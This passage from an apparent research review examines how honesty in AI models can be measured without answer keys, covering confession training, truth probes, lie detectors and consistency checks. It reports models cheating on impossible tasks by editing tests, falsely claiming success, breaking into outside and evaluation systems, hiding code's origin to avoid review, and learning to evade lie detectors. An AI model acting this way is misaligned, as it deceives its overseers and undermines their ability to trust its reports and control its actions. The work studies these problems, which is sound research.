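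When researchers plant a secret, they know what the model should confess. In *Spilling the Beans*, the hidden aim was in the system prompt, so the model could repeat it. Li and colleagues found that the model reported what it had been told to do, whether or not it had succeeded. An aim that developed during training would not be written down anywhere. The model might act on it without being able to describe it, and training the model to be more willing to confess would not help with that.

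Putting the secret in the system prompt also makes it harder to tell an honest reporter from a human simulator. A model that simulates the interrogator, who can't see the system prompt, would deny having a hidden aim, but a model that simulates someone who has read the system prompt would admit it. The researchers who wrote the training labels knew which answers were wrong, so the model could have learned to predict a well-informed reader like them. If an aim existed only in the model's weights, no reader could find it by looking at the conversation.

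Training a secret into a model's weights brings the experiment closer to the real problem but makes it harder to be sure what the model believes. Smith and Chughtai (2025) discuss how hard it is to establish that a model is being strategically deceptive. In an example attributed to them, a model trained to say that the sky is green is lying only if it still believes the sky is blue. It might instead have come to believe the claim, or say it as a reflex.

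*Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) surveys seven families of models trained to deceive and finds only limited evidence in most of them that the models believe the opposite of what they say. The developers had usually checked that the deceptive behaviour appeared, but not that a consistent belief lay behind it. If a method fails to make such a model confess, the reason may be that the model had no contrary belief to reveal.

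Proving that a model holds the hidden belief is itself a kind of lie detection, so researchers can only include lies that they can detect in some way. A test built from these lies will tend to overstate how well a method works on lies nobody can detect. Confessions can also be misleading. Before any special training, Meta's Llama 3.3 70B admitted on 17% to 27% of yes/no questions to hidden goals and similar misconduct that nobody had trained into it. Training that only made the model say yes more often would look like progress unless researchers also questioned models with nothing to hide, as Li and colleagues did.

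Cooney and colleagues built 13 models that give better evidence of what they believe. The models reason openly about a secret in their written working but deny it in their answers. In one family, the model knows the user's gender and uses it to shape its answers, but claims not to know it. The researchers tested for this belief indirectly, using new tasks in which the model would benefit from acting on it. These tests give better evidence than a model's own statement, although the researchers had also trained the written working.

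The censored models fall somewhere in between. Their dishonesty came from commercial training. When told that another model had written their answers, they could judge the truth of those answers almost as well as an uncensored model, so they clearly have much of the relevant information. But their pretraining text probably contained both official Chinese accounts and foreign ones, and a model can learn to produce each in its usual setting without treating either as a lie. One of the best prompts asked the model to continue a dialogue as an "Unbiased AI". The model's success shows that it could give the other account, but not that it had regarded its first answer as false.

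Even a reliable confession would miss some dishonesty. Anthropic points out in a study of lie detectors that a model can hide a lot without saying anything false. In self-report fine-tuning, the model is asked whether its previous answer was true, so it doesn't have to mention what it left out. In the best training data for the censored models, the question is whether the answer was fully honest and unbiased, which covers more.

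### Checkable questions about the model itself

Researchers cannot plant a known answer to some questions about a model, such as whether it has experiences or desires that matter morally. Perez and Long (2023), in *Towards Evaluating AI Systems for Moral Status Using Self-Reports*, did not trust what models said about this, because language models learn from human descriptions of feelings, and developers may reward or penalize claims to have them. They proposed training models to answer many checkable questions about themselves, such as how likely they are to get a problem right. If the skill carried over to quite different checkable questions, it might also carry over to questions about pain or desire.

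The proposal depends on *introspection*, which here means answering based on one's own internal states. A model that has read papers about AI could answer many questions about itself without introspection, so Perez and Long wanted to control for what it could have learned from outside. They also recommended removing incentives to give particular answers and training a general tendency to tell the truth. Afterwards, researchers would check whether the answers stayed the same in different contexts and across similar models, whether they held up against contrary evidence, and whether internal states of a plausible kind had caused them. Perez and Long were not confident that this would make the reports reliable, and they warned that the training might change the states it was meant to reveal.

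Later experiments give the first step some support. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) describes one in which researchers trained models to make choices using random preferences. A model choosing a flat, for example, might give price a large weight and size a small one. The training data contained only the choices, not the weights. When asked, two models reported weights that correlated at 0.54 and 0.50 with those behind their choices. Training on accurate reports raised these correlations to 0.74 and 0.75 on topics left out of that training. Reports about preferences the models already had also improved, from 0.46 to 0.71 and from 0.40 to 0.70.

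The weights were random, so the models could not have guessed them from common sense, and the models gave their reports in separate conversations, so they could not infer the weights from their earlier choices. But training might have stored a fact about each preference, which the model later retrieved. The report would still be accurate, but it would be less useful for Perez and Long's purpose, because there is no reason to expect training to have stored a correct fact about whether the model feels pain. *Introspection Adapters* (2026) leaves the same possibility open. It trained models to describe behaviours they had learned, and the skill transferred broadly to new behaviours, but the study did not test whether the models were introspecting in the strict sense.

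In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) asked 12 models how often they would misbehave or make mistakes in various situations, then compared the predictions with what the models did on nine evaluations. The average correlation was 0.04. It rose to 0.24 when the models saw the exact test items, but asking what "capable AI agents in general" would do gave 0.28, and averaging other models' predictions about themselves gave 0.35. The models seemed to be describing a typical AI assistant, and they gave more flattering answers when asked about themselves.

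Training helped only with the kind of question the models had practised. After learning to predict features of its next response, such as its second word, Llama 3.3 70B improved from 45.8% to 73.6% on new categories of such questions. The correlation between its reports of its general tendencies and its behaviour barely changed, from 0.18 to 0.19. Training a model on its own record of behaviour also changed that behaviour, so the model was partly describing how it used to behave, a problem Perez and Long had anticipated.

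The two sets of results are compatible. In the preference experiment, the reports transferred to new subjects but were still about the same kind of thing. Blandfort and Pawar found little transfer between different kinds of self-knowledge, even though all of them could be checked. A question about pain is further from the training than any of these kinds, so good scores on checkable self-reports are weak grounds for believing the answer.

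*Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) tests a way to judge a model's report about itself without knowing whether the report is true. The researchers trained models only to make choices, and some of these models could then describe their preferences accurately. In those models, the parts of the network that represented the preferences also appeared to produce the reports. A report is more credible if it has the same cause as the behaviour it describes than if it is copied from human writing. So far the method has worked only on simple preferences in one family of models. It can distinguish groups of faithful models from groups of unfaithful ones, but it cannot assess a single model.

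## Truth probes and lie detectors outside their training data

A probe reads a model's internal activations, so unlike a confession, it doesn't depend on the model admitting anything. If a probe could detect whether a model represents its own answer as true, researchers could use it to measure honesty on questions that nobody can check. But they have to build and test the probe on questions with known answers, so they first need to find out whether it works on other questions.

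### How a linear probe works

As a language model processes a text, each of its layers represents every word or piece of a word as a long list of numbers, 4,096 of them in Llama 3.1 8B. A *linear probe* multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results and turns the total into a probability. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, use this formula:

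P(true) = 1 / (1 + exp(−*w* · (*h* − *μ*)))

Here *h* is the list of numbers the model computes at the end of a statement, *μ* is the average of *h* over the training statements, and *w* is the list of weights. The curve is the same as in the Rasch model. Researchers give the model statements they have labelled true or false, such as "The city of Paris is in France", and adjust *w* until the probabilities fit the labels. The weights define a *truth direction*, along which true statements should lie further than false ones.

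Researchers usually evaluate a probe by its *AUROC*, the probability that the probe scores a randomly chosen true statement higher than a randomly chosen false one. A perfect probe has an AUROC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5. A value below 0.5 means the probe tends to rank false statements above true ones.

A probe can score almost perfectly on statements like those it was trained on without detecting truth. Poulis and colleagues trained a probe on the early layers of Llama 3.1 8B, using affirmative statements about cities. On negated statements, such as "The city of Paris is not in Australia", its AUROC was close to 0. It may have been detecting whether the city and the country belong together. Probes on the middle layers did not have this problem.

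Even the better probes did poorly on harder statements. Poulis and colleagues used claims that exactly two cities in a list are in a certain country. A probe trained on lists of two cities scored 0.57 on lists of five, but one trained on lists of five scored 0.82, so the activations contained information that the first probe missed. A probe trained and tested on sums with three operations scored only 0.59 with one of the prompts, so the model may never have computed the answer in that case. All four models in the study were small, with 2 to 9 billion parameters.

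### Contrast-consistent search

*Contrast-consistent search* (CCS) looks for a truth direction without labels. Collin Burns, who later led the weak-to-strong study, introduced it with three colleagues in 2022. It relies on the fact that "yes" and "no" can't both be the right answer to the same question.

Researchers make two copies of each question, one ending in "Yes" and the other in "No", and record the model's activations at the end of each. They then subtract the average "Yes" activation from all the "Yes" activations and do the same for "No". Otherwise, the probe could simply detect which word came last. The probe gives each copy a probability of being true, *p*₊ for "Yes" and *p*₋ for "No", and training adjusts the weights to make this loss as small as possible across all the questions:

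Loss = (*p*₊ − (1 − *p*₋))² + min(*p*₊, *p*₋)²

The first term measures consistency and is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. A probe could achieve that by answering 0.5 every time, so the second term rewards confidence by shrinking as the smaller probability approaches zero. Probabilities of 0.5 and 0.5 give a loss of 0.25, while 0.9 and 0.1 give 0.01.

The formula doesn't refer to truth, and any property that holds for exactly one of the two answers can satisfy it, including "a typical person would accept this answer". An honest reporter's answers and a human simulator's answers could therefore both bring the loss to zero. Swapping the two probabilities also doesn't change the loss, so someone has to decide which end of the direction means "true".

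### Truth of different kinds

In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (February 2026), Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues tested how far probes carry over from one kind of truth to another. They used statements that are true by definition, facts about the world, logical inferences, facts about fictional worlds ("Peter Pan can fly") and judgements about right and wrong. They also made two sets of lies. In the *sycophantic* set, the model answers a science question neutrally, then switches to the answer preferred by a user who claims to be an expert. In the *expectation-inverted* set, the prompt asks the model to pretend to be a dishonest person, so a true statement breaks the user's expectation and counts as the lie.

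These are the results for Llama 3.3 70B:

| Probe trained on | Tested on | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Any one set | New examples from the same set | Above 0.95 |
| One of the five kinds of truth | The other four | High |
| One of the five kinds of truth | Sycophantic or expectation-inverted lies | About 0.55 |
| Expectation-inverted lies | The five kinds of truth | About 0.28 |
| All the sets together | Each set | About as high as the best single probe |

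The expectation-inverted results depend partly on how honesty is defined. Under the definition used here, a model is honest when it states a truth it believes, whatever the user asked for. A probe that tracked literal truth would get the labels in this set backwards and score close to 0, while one that tracked the user's expectations would score close to 1. The probes scored 0.55, which suggests that they tracked neither consistently.

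The failure on sycophantic lies is more worrying, since developers want to detect them. Some of these apparent lies may have been changes of mind, because a model could reasonably give weight to the opinion of someone who claims to be a physics professor. Ying and colleagues reduced this problem by keeping only cases where the model had been confident in its first answer, or only cases where that answer had been correct. The results were similar either way.

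Ordinary chatbot training seems to have made the problem worse. Probes trained on four of the kinds of truth scored 0.74 on sycophantic lies in the pretrained-only version of Llama 70B and 0.62 in the chat version. Further training can therefore change how a model represents dishonesty, so a probe that worked before may not work afterwards.

### Why poor transfer does not rule out a shared direction

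The model may represent sycophantic lies and factual errors in related ways despite the score of 0.55, as Ying and colleagues explain. Suppose two numbers in the model's activations matter. The first is 1 for true answers and −1 for false ones, whatever the subject. The second is 3 for true answers and −3 for false ones on factual questions, but is randomly 3 or −3 when a user is pressing for an answer.

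A probe trained on facts might add the two numbers and call a positive total true. It would always be right on facts. When a user applies pressure, a true answer would total 4 or −2 and a false one 2 or −4, so the probe would be right half the time. The first number still separates true from false perfectly in both settings, but training on facts alone does not favor it over the total, whereas training on both settings would.

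The probe that Ying and colleagues trained on examples from every set shows that directions like this exist in real models. The first general direction they extracted was 85% accurate on logical statements and 100% accurate on a test involving insider trading, with the other sets in between. This shows that researchers can find a shared direction when they have labels for every kind of truth they care about, but an unsupervisable domain has no labels.

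A shared direction may also be a combination of separate ones. When Ying and colleagues pushed a smaller model's activations along the general direction, the model became slightly worse at preferring correct answers to factual questions. Pushing along most of the subject-specific directions made it slightly better. The researchers suggest that the model may use only the specific directions, and that the general one combines them. If so, there is little reason to expect the general direction to cover a kind of truth missing from its training data.

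They also found a way to predict transfer. Ordinary measures of the angle between two probes count every dimension equally, but the activations in their data vary mostly along fewer than 100 of 8,192 dimensions. Their measure gives more weight to the dimensions that vary:

Similarity = *w*ₐᵀΣ*w*ᵦ / (√(*w*ₐᵀΣ*w*ₐ) × √(*w*ᵦᵀΣ*w*ᵦ))

Here *w*ₐ and *w*ᵦ are the weights of the two probes, and Σ describes how the activations vary in the test domain. This similarity accounted for 98% of the variation in transfer between sets, compared with 56% for the ordinary measure. But calculating it requires *w*ᵦ, which comes from a probe trained on the test domain, so it can't predict transfer to a domain without labels.

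### Truth and the expected answer

A probe trained on well-behaved answers has the same problem as a model trained by a reliable checker. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) studies probes trained only on cases where the model gives the answer its instructions call for. There the true answer and the prescribed answer always match, so the probe may learn either, and testing it on more examples of the same kind can't show which. Such a probe can fail even when the truth is still easy to read from the activations. In one test, adding labelled examples where the two answers differ let a probe recover the truth perfectly.

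*Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) suggests this problem is common. Most earlier probes scored between 0.86 and 0.94 on a basic test in which the model plays a character who denies facts. Nearly all of them scored below chance on another test, designed to show whether probes respond to compliance instead of lying.

Rewording a question can reduce a probe's accuracy more than changing the subject. In *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses*, Zolfaghari (2026) trained pairs of models, one on correct answers and one on plausible wrong ones, and then trained probes to tell their activations apart. For four of the five pairs, the probes worked almost perfectly on exam questions from other subjects. On paraphrases of the original questions, they did little better than guessing. Zolfaghari does not claim that the models trained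 on wrong answers knew the right ones, so the study is more about the reliability of probes than about honesty.

### Three difficulties for methods without labels

Label-free methods like CCS have done well on standard benchmarks, but those benchmarks may be unusually easy for them. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested such methods on data with three difficult features that real problems often have. The methods included CCS, other probes and several ways of prompting a model. The researchers also tested the easy-to-hard approach, using a probe trained on labelled comparisons of numbers. The models were the base versions of Llama 3.1 8B and 70B.

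The first difficulty is that a model may represent something else more prominently than truth. The researchers took pairs of solutions to grade-school mathematics problems, one right and one wrong, and added a character who agreed with one of the two at random. This lowered most methods' accuracy by more than 10 percentage points. Extra punctuation lowered it by less than 5 points for most methods, and a change of tense by less than 2. The researchers also asked for the factual correctness of politicians' statements, but nearly every method produced labels that matched political leaning better than correctness. Only the group of methods that combined many probes avoided this mistake, and it made a similar one on comments from a news site.

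Label-free probes can also do badly when their training data are unbalanced. A developer looking for malicious computer commands will mostly have harmless examples. CCS subtracts the average "Yes" activation, and if "Yes" is the right answer to every training question, this can remove the signal the probe needs. When the training data were 99% or 100% harmless, no label-free method had an AUROC above 0.75. The easy-to-hard probe doesn't use those data, and it reached 0.87 on the larger model but only 0.67 on the smaller one. On mathematics, however, CCS did as well with only wrong solutions in its training data as with a balanced set.

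The last difficulty is that some questions have no definite answer. Canavan and colleagues mixed mathematics solutions with political opinions. A good method would give extreme scores to the solutions and middling scores to the opinions. Some methods ranked the solutions well, with an AUROC above 0.8, but all of them were about as confident about politics as about mathematics, or more so. One prompting method marked every liberal opinion as correct.

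No method did well on all three. Canavan and colleagues also tried combining many probes, and combining label-free training with easy labelled data, but these only helped sometimes. The tests were generous in some respects. For example, the researchers decided which end of a label-free probe meant "true" by choosing whichever scored better against the known answers, which a developer without an answer key couldn't do. On the other hand, they tested no methods that fine-tune the model, and some of their mixtures of data were artificial.

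Canavan and colleagues warn most strongly about *silent failure*. People most need a label-free method when they have no correct answers to check it against. If CCS settles on political leaning, it can still have a low loss and give confident scores, and nothing in its output will look wrong. Their example is a method meant to detect AI systems breaking the law in ways that people wouldn't notice. The developers might learn only after a disaster that it didn't work. Success on an ordinary benchmark would not have revealed the problem, so the researchers recommend testing methods on data that contain the difficulties expected in use.

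### Lie detectors and new kinds of lie

Unlike a truth probe, a lie detector judges whether a model is contradicting what it believes, so it should not flag honest mistakes. *Did you lie?*, which built the models with better-verified hidden beliefs, also tested lie detectors on those models. The table gives the median *balanced accuracy*, which is the average of the share of lies flagged and the share of honest answers not flagged. Guessing gives 0.5.

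| Detector | Lies a prompt asked for | Lies trained into the model |
|---|---|---|
| Probe trained on prompts to be honest or deceptive | 0.85 | 0.52 |
| Probe on the model's answer to "did you lie?" | 0.81 | 0.65 |
| Classifier using the model's answers to unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 |

Part of the drop comes from the cut-off that separates lies from honest answers. The first probe's AUROC, which doesn't depend on a cut-off, fell less, from 0.91 to 0.75. The probe still ranked many lies above honest answers, but a cut-off set on ordinary text no longer separated them. Without labelled examples from the new setting, a developer would have trouble finding a better one.

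A language model that read the written reasoning did much better, at 0.82, but the researchers had kept only cases where the reasoning revealed the belief. They conclude that current detectors can't support confident claims about what a model believes. They think detectors are more likely to be useful as one of several tools in an audit, where even a weak signal can help.

Another way to build a detector is to fine-tune a language model to recognize lies. In *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize* (August 2026), Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues at Anthropic collected about 200,000 labelled examples from eight model families. The lies came from the 12 settings mentioned earlier and included false statements made on behalf of an employer and deliberately bad chess moves. The researchers trained Google's Gemma 3 models on half of the types of lie to answer whether a transcript contained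 a lie, then tested them on the other half.

On the types used in training, AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.95. On new types it levelled off at 0.70 to 0.75, barely better than asking the model without training. Larger models often did better with a simple prompt. Qwen3-235B reached 0.98 to 0.99, although some of the lies were easy to spot because the transcript included an instruction to lie.

Ying and colleagues trained their probe on every kind of truth and tested it on those same kinds, so its success does not conflict with this result. Hopkins and colleagues held half of the kinds back, which is closer to the situation of a developer facing an unfamiliar lie. They found that mixing more kinds into the training data did not improve transfer, but that surface resemblance did predict it. A detector trained on models denying one ability could recognize models hiding their skill at chess, but a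 detector trained on factual lies did not work on role-play.

Hopkins and colleagues offer three possible explanations. First, a model may have no access to the cause of its own answer. In one setting, a star beside an option leads the model to choose it, and the model then justifies the choice without mentioning the star. If the part of the network that writes the explanation never received that information, training can't teach the model to report it. Smith and Chughtai had already raised the other two explanations as doubts. The model may be responding by reflex, such as agreeing with a user when unsure, or it may believe what it says while playing a role. Labels were a problem throughout, and about a quarter of them changed when the researchers had GPT-5 review them with full information.

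All three explanations concern cases where the model may not have been hiding anything. They may also help explain why self-report fine-tuning transferred better, since there the model's instructions contained the secret. But a large prompted model's high score is only modestly reassuring, because the model can often spot a lie in someone else's transcript by knowing the facts, and it may not know them when the question is one nobody can answer.

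### When a lie detector steers training

If a detector works reasonably well, developers will be tempted to train with it. Cundy and Gleave (2025), of the research group FAR.AI, studied the consequences in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*. They trained a probe on a small number of examples with trusted labels and used it to sort pairs of answers, one truthful and one deceptive. An expensive reviewer who can recognize lies examined the answers the probe flagged, and a cheap reviewer who tends to prefer lies judged the rest. They simulated both reviewers with fixed rewards of 2 for an undetected lie, 1 for the truth and −1 for a detected lie.

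Under these rewards, the best possible strategy is still to lie without detection. Whether training found that strategy depended on three conditions:

- **The detector's accuracy.** With a detector that caught 95% of lies, 8% of the trained model's answers were deceptive. With one that caught 57%, the figure was 93%, and nearly all of those answers passed the detector.
- **The amount of exploration.** Those results came from reinforcement learning. A method that learns only from a fixed set of answer pairs, without trying out answers of its own, kept deception below 25% with realistic detectors.
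- **The distance from the starting model.** A strong penalty for moving away from an already honest model kept the answers more honest, especially when the detector was weak.

When the detector was accurate, the training data contained too few undetected lies for the reward model to learn to prefer them. Honesty therefore depended on training not reaching the behavior with the highest reward, which was undetected lying. A stronger reward model might learn to prefer undetected lies from fewer examples, so it was unclear whether the method would work on larger models.

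In June 2026, Hollinsworth and colleagues reported that undetected lies became less common as models got larger, at least up to 405 billion parameters. They used detectors set to catch 99% of lies in the training data. Undetected lies made up 34% of answers from a Llama model with 1 billion parameters and 14% of answers from the largest model. When the detector was weaker, larger reward models learned to prefer undetected lies more strongly, but larger models also started reinforcement learning with fewer lies, which more than offset this effect.

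The detectors again did worse on data unlike their training data. Each was set to catch 90% of lies. A detector trained on similar conversations wrongly flagged 0.3% of Llama's honest answers and 1.9% of Qwen's. According to Hollinsworth and colleagues, detectors trained on other datasets wrongly flagged 3.7% to 14% of Llama's honest answers. For Qwen, a detector trained on the MASK honesty benchmark wrongly flagged 43% to 67%. At that rate, the expensive reviewers would have to read much of the material the detector was supposed to filter out. Detectors trained on text from other models also did badly on a model's own answers.

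Even setting these cut-offs required labelled lies from the new conversations. The researchers could count undetected lies only because every lie in their data contradicted facts given in the prompt, so another model could check it. On questions without an answer key, developers who saw fewer flags couldn't tell whether the model had become honest or had learned to avoid the detector. Cundy and Gleave recommend keeping a further monitor out of training to watch for such evasion. Developers would have to show that this monitor also works on the questions they can't check.

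## Evidence where no answer key exists

Researchers need labelled lies to train or calibrate a lie detector, and they can't label answers to a question nobody can answer. Those answers can still provide evidence about a model's honesty. The task may be one where any claim of success must be false, two answers may contradict each other, or events may reveal the correct answer a year later. People can also watch models do real work and judge it by hand, though this is slow.

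### Tasks that cannot succeed

Suppose a programmer asks for a function that passes two tests, one requiring it to return 4 for a certain input and the other requiring 5 for the same input. No legitimate function can pass both. A model that reports success has either misreported the result or cheated, for example by editing the tests. To catch this, the evaluator only needs proof that no correct solution exists.

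Cheating and lying are different acts, though. A model can edit a test and say so, or it can attempt the task without cheating, fail and report success. The two rates that Bowkis and colleagues cite don't show which model is more honest, because the rate for Claude Opus 4.7 measures attempts to cheat and the rate for GPT-5.5 measures false reports.

Developers publish such rates in a *system card*, a report on their tests of a new model. *Reward Hacking*, a page of notes on Anthropic's card for Claude Mythos Preview, gives cheating rates with and without an instruction not to cheat:

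| Impossible task | Model | No instruction | Told not to cheat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | Claude Opus 4.6 | 45.0% | 37.5% |
| Coding | Claude Mythos Preview | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| Operating a computer through its screen | Claude Opus 4.6 | 24.0% | 31.6% |
| Operating a computer through its screen | Claude Mythos Preview | 13.3% | 3.8% |

The instruction nearly halved Mythos Preview's cheating rate on coding, so some of the cheating probably came from a loose reading of the task. With the instruction, Opus 4.6's rate on the screen tasks went up.

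Newer models do better on similar tests. One test in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives the model a task that would normally require a web search, but the search tool is broken. An honest answer has to mention this. At the highest reasoning effort, the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed to mention it ten times as often as GPT-6 Astra. On coding tasks chosen to provoke misleading reports, Sol misrepresented its work four times as often as Astra.

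OpenAI also took very difficult hacking exercises, some of them perhaps impossible, and planted an easier route to the answer that required breaking into a system outside the assignment. Sol mounted a substantial attack on that system in 55.4% of attempts. Astra never did, and it solved the assigned problem legitimately 1.3% of the time. This tests restraint more than honesty, but it bears on transfer because OpenAI had penalized cheating wherever it came up in training, without building training tasks that resembled this one. OpenAI warns that a rate of zero on two planted systems is limited evidence about other tasks.

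A low rate of false success claims on impossible tasks may only mean that the model gives up easily, since a model that called every hard task impossible would never make such a claim. Evaluators therefore need to mix in solvable tasks that look just as hard, much as Li and colleagues questioned models that had nothing to hide.

Bowkis and colleagues treat impossible tasks as the extreme case of hard ones, and suggest that overselling gets worse as tasks get harder. This seems plausible for coding. But most work that nobody can grade has better and worse answers, and the temptation is to present a weak result as a strong one. A model could learn to admit total failure and still oversell weak results. Researchers could come closer to testing for this by randomly shuffling the treatment labels in a dataset, then asking a model what the treatment did. Shuffling leaves no real effect to find,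 so any confident finding would be unjustified, even in a field where experts disagree about how to interpret real data.

The counts also depend on noticing the cheating. AISI, the UK's AI Security Institute, revised its automated monitor several times and still treats its rates as lower bounds because the monitor may miss cases. In one of its examples, a misconfigured hacking test had become impossible, and the model wrote and ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's evaluation systems. This set off a security alert, but most cheats are harder to notice.

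### Answers that have to fit together

Suppose a model gives a 70% chance that a bridge will open by the end of 2030 and, in a separate conversation, a 50% chance that it will not. Exactly one of these will happen, so the probabilities should add up to 100%, but they add up to 120%. If the model had to trade at its own prices, someone could sell it a ticket paying $1 on each outcome, collect $1.20 in total, pay out $1 and keep 20 cents either way. Compared with any pair of probabilities that adds up to 100%, at least one of the model's numbers is off by ten points or more. A researcher can detect this error without waiting until 2030.

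A model that answers 70% and 30% passes, but so would one that answers 5% and 95%, or any other pair that adds up to 100%. Further checks help a little. The chance that the bridge opens by 2028 can't exceed the chance that it opens by 2030, and the chance that it opens and also carries trains can't exceed the chance that it opens. A model that wrongly assumes construction has begun can still pass all of these checks, because they only test whether its answers are consistent with each other.

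The probabilities of Christiano's idealized checker are always coherent, so a human simulator that copied them perfectly would also pass every consistency check while reporting that the stolen diamond was safe.

Failing a consistency check is more informative than passing one. In *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (2023), Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr looked for contradictions in AI models' chess evaluations, forecasts and legal decisions. A chess engine gave opposite evaluations of equivalent positions. GPT-4 predicted that sports records would improve and then worsen, which is impossible. An AI judge granted bail only after the researchers added a felony to the defendant's history. These checks can expose mistakes even in a system that plays chess better than any person. They don't show that a mistake was a lie, because an honest but confused model also contradicts itself.

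Paleka and colleagues followed this up in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024), measuring inconsistency by the profit a trader could make from it, as in the bridge example. Forecasters with more consistent answers also tended to score better once the events had happened, so consistency is a useful early sign of accuracy. The link might not hold if a model were trained to be consistent, because a model can become consistent without learning anything about the world.

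*Peer prediction* compares the answers of different respondents. Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser proposed a version in 2005 for settings such as product reviews, where nobody can say which opinion is correct. Suppose two models independently judge whether an experiment is sound, half of such experiments are sound, and each model's own reading is right 80% of the time. If the first model reads the experiment as sound, the chance that the second does too is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2, or 68%. If the first reads it as unsound, the chance that the second reads it as sound is 32%. The evaluator uses the first model's report to choose between these two predictions of the second model's report, then scores the first model on how accurate the chosen prediction was. As long as the second model is honest, the first does best by reporting its real reading.

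The condition about the second model matters because two models can agree without being honest. If both call every long paper sound and every short one unsound, they will predict each other perfectly and get more reward than two honest models would. Two models that both simulate the same human checker would also agree. Bowkis and colleagues point out that AI systems share weights, data and training methods, so their mistakes are likely to coincide more than those of human researchers. Using models from several companies should help, though these companies train on much of the same text.

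### Answers that arrive later

A forecast has no answer key when a model makes it, but it gets one later. Researchers can set up a similar test with experiments that finished after the model's training data ended. The model predicts the result from the experiment's plan, and researchers then look up what happened.

The test is only as good as the precautions taken before anyone knows the outcome:

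| Fix in advance | What can go wrong otherwise |
|---|---|
| The exact wording of each question, and who decides the answer | A generous judge counts a near miss as a success |
| The full list of questions | People who write questions afterwards tend to ask about things that happened |
| The model version, its instructions and its search tools | An updated model or a recent web page contains the answer |
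| The number of attempts and how to combine them | The luckiest of fifty attempts looks like skill |
| The scoring rule | Researchers can pick whichever rule flatters the model |

Dates need extra care with finished research because a result may appear in a talk or draft months before publication, and developers often continue training a model on newer material after pretraining.

A good forecasting record is not the same as honest reporting. One common measure, the *Brier score*, is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. If a model believes an event has probability *p* but reports *r*, and its belief is well founded, its average score will be:

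Expected score = *p*(1 − *p*) + (*r* − *p*)²

The first term depends on how well informed the model is. The second is the penalty for misreporting, which is zero only when the model reports what it believes. A model that believes 60% but reports 90% has an expected score of 0.24 + 0.09 = 0.33. A less informed model that believes 50% and reports it honestly has an expected score of 0.25, which is better because lower scores are better. If the first model had reported 65%, its expected score would have been about 0.24, beating the honest model's while still exaggerating, so the score alone can't separate skill from honesty.

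Outcomes don't reveal *p* either. Suppose events to which a model gives a 90% chance happen 60% of the time. The model may have represented the chance as 60% and exaggerated, or it may have been sincerely overconfident. To tell these apart, researchers need another measure of its belief. They could ask for the same forecast neutrally and then under pressure, as Ren and colleagues do with facts. They could also give the model a decision that depends on the event, such as whether to route a shipment through a port where workers may strike. If the model forecasts a 90% chance of a strike and still routes the goods through that port, it doesn't seem to rely on its own forecast. A probe might offer a third measure, though it may not work on new material.

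Waiting for answers also has drawbacks. Paleka and colleagues released questions that resolve in 2028, by which time developers will probably have replaced any model that answers them now. Some important questions never resolve. A disaster might settle whether a particular system was safe, but no future event will show how much an experiment about scheming proved.

### Watching models at work

Greenblatt complains that current models oversell their results, based on using them for large projects. There he could compare a model's summary with the underlying work, which few benchmarks allow. But an impression doesn't measure how often models oversell, and an expert notices only the overselling that doesn't fool him.

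His observation that it happens mostly on harder tasks could also be explained by models failing those tasks more often. Suppose a model fails 10% of easy tasks and 60% of hard ones, and conceals half of its failures in each case. It will mislead people on 5% of the easy tasks and 30% of the hard ones, even though it is equally honest about failure on both. Researchers should therefore compare the share of failures that the model conceals. They can measure this directly on impossible tasks, because the model always fails them, but on ordinary tasks somebody first has to find the failures.

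Some claims in a report on hard-to-check work are easy to check. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5 describes shortcomings its staff saw while using the model. The model once said it had tested its work from end to end when it hadn't, and once concluded from a test it had never run that it had found a security problem. It also tried to pass off its code as a person's to avoid a second review. A log of the commands shows whether a test ran, even if nobody can say whether the conclusion was right. Comparing a model's report with the log is probably the easiest honesty test to run on research agents, though a model could describe every step truthfully and still exaggerate what the steps proved.

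Judging the substance takes much longer. Epoch AI, a research group, graded models on its own staff's tasks, such as graphic design and planning research projects, by the standards it applies to people. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reported that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led in October with an average of 65%. A month later, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of six newer or comparable models met those standards on any task. Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two score about the same on Epoch's index of ordinary benchmarks.

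Other evaluations also show a contrast between checkable and open-ended work. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, tested Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, and the model solved some that no public model had solved in METR's tests. On an open-ended research task, the same model chose poor measures of success and prioritized the wrong information. In September 2026, METR judged the then-unreleased Mythos 5.2 a substantial step up from Fable 5.1 "on verifiable tasks". *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Anthropic's account of a biology exercise in which Mythos 5.2 overestimated the novelty of a minor variation on existing work.

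These findings are mostly about judgement. A model that sincerely mistakes a small variation for a discovery misleads its reader without being dishonest. Epoch's most relevant result is that models preferred their own output to better human work. Either poor judgement or biased reporting could explain that preference. To tell which, a grader could ask the model to score its work against Epoch's criteria, then present the same work in a new conversation as somebody else's. If the model gave it a lower score the second time, it would have seen faults that it hadn't reported when the work was presented as its own.

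Developers can observe far more work than any team can grade by hand. OpenAI took 54,218 coding tasks that its staff had given to earlier models and had GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra each redo the last step in simulation. Another model then flagged misconduct, most of which was mild, such as overstating confidence or claiming too much success. Mild flags fell from 19.46% of tasks for Sol to 13.62% for Astra, with declines in categories including deception and concealed uncertainty. Serious flags fell from 73 for Sol to 34 for Astra.

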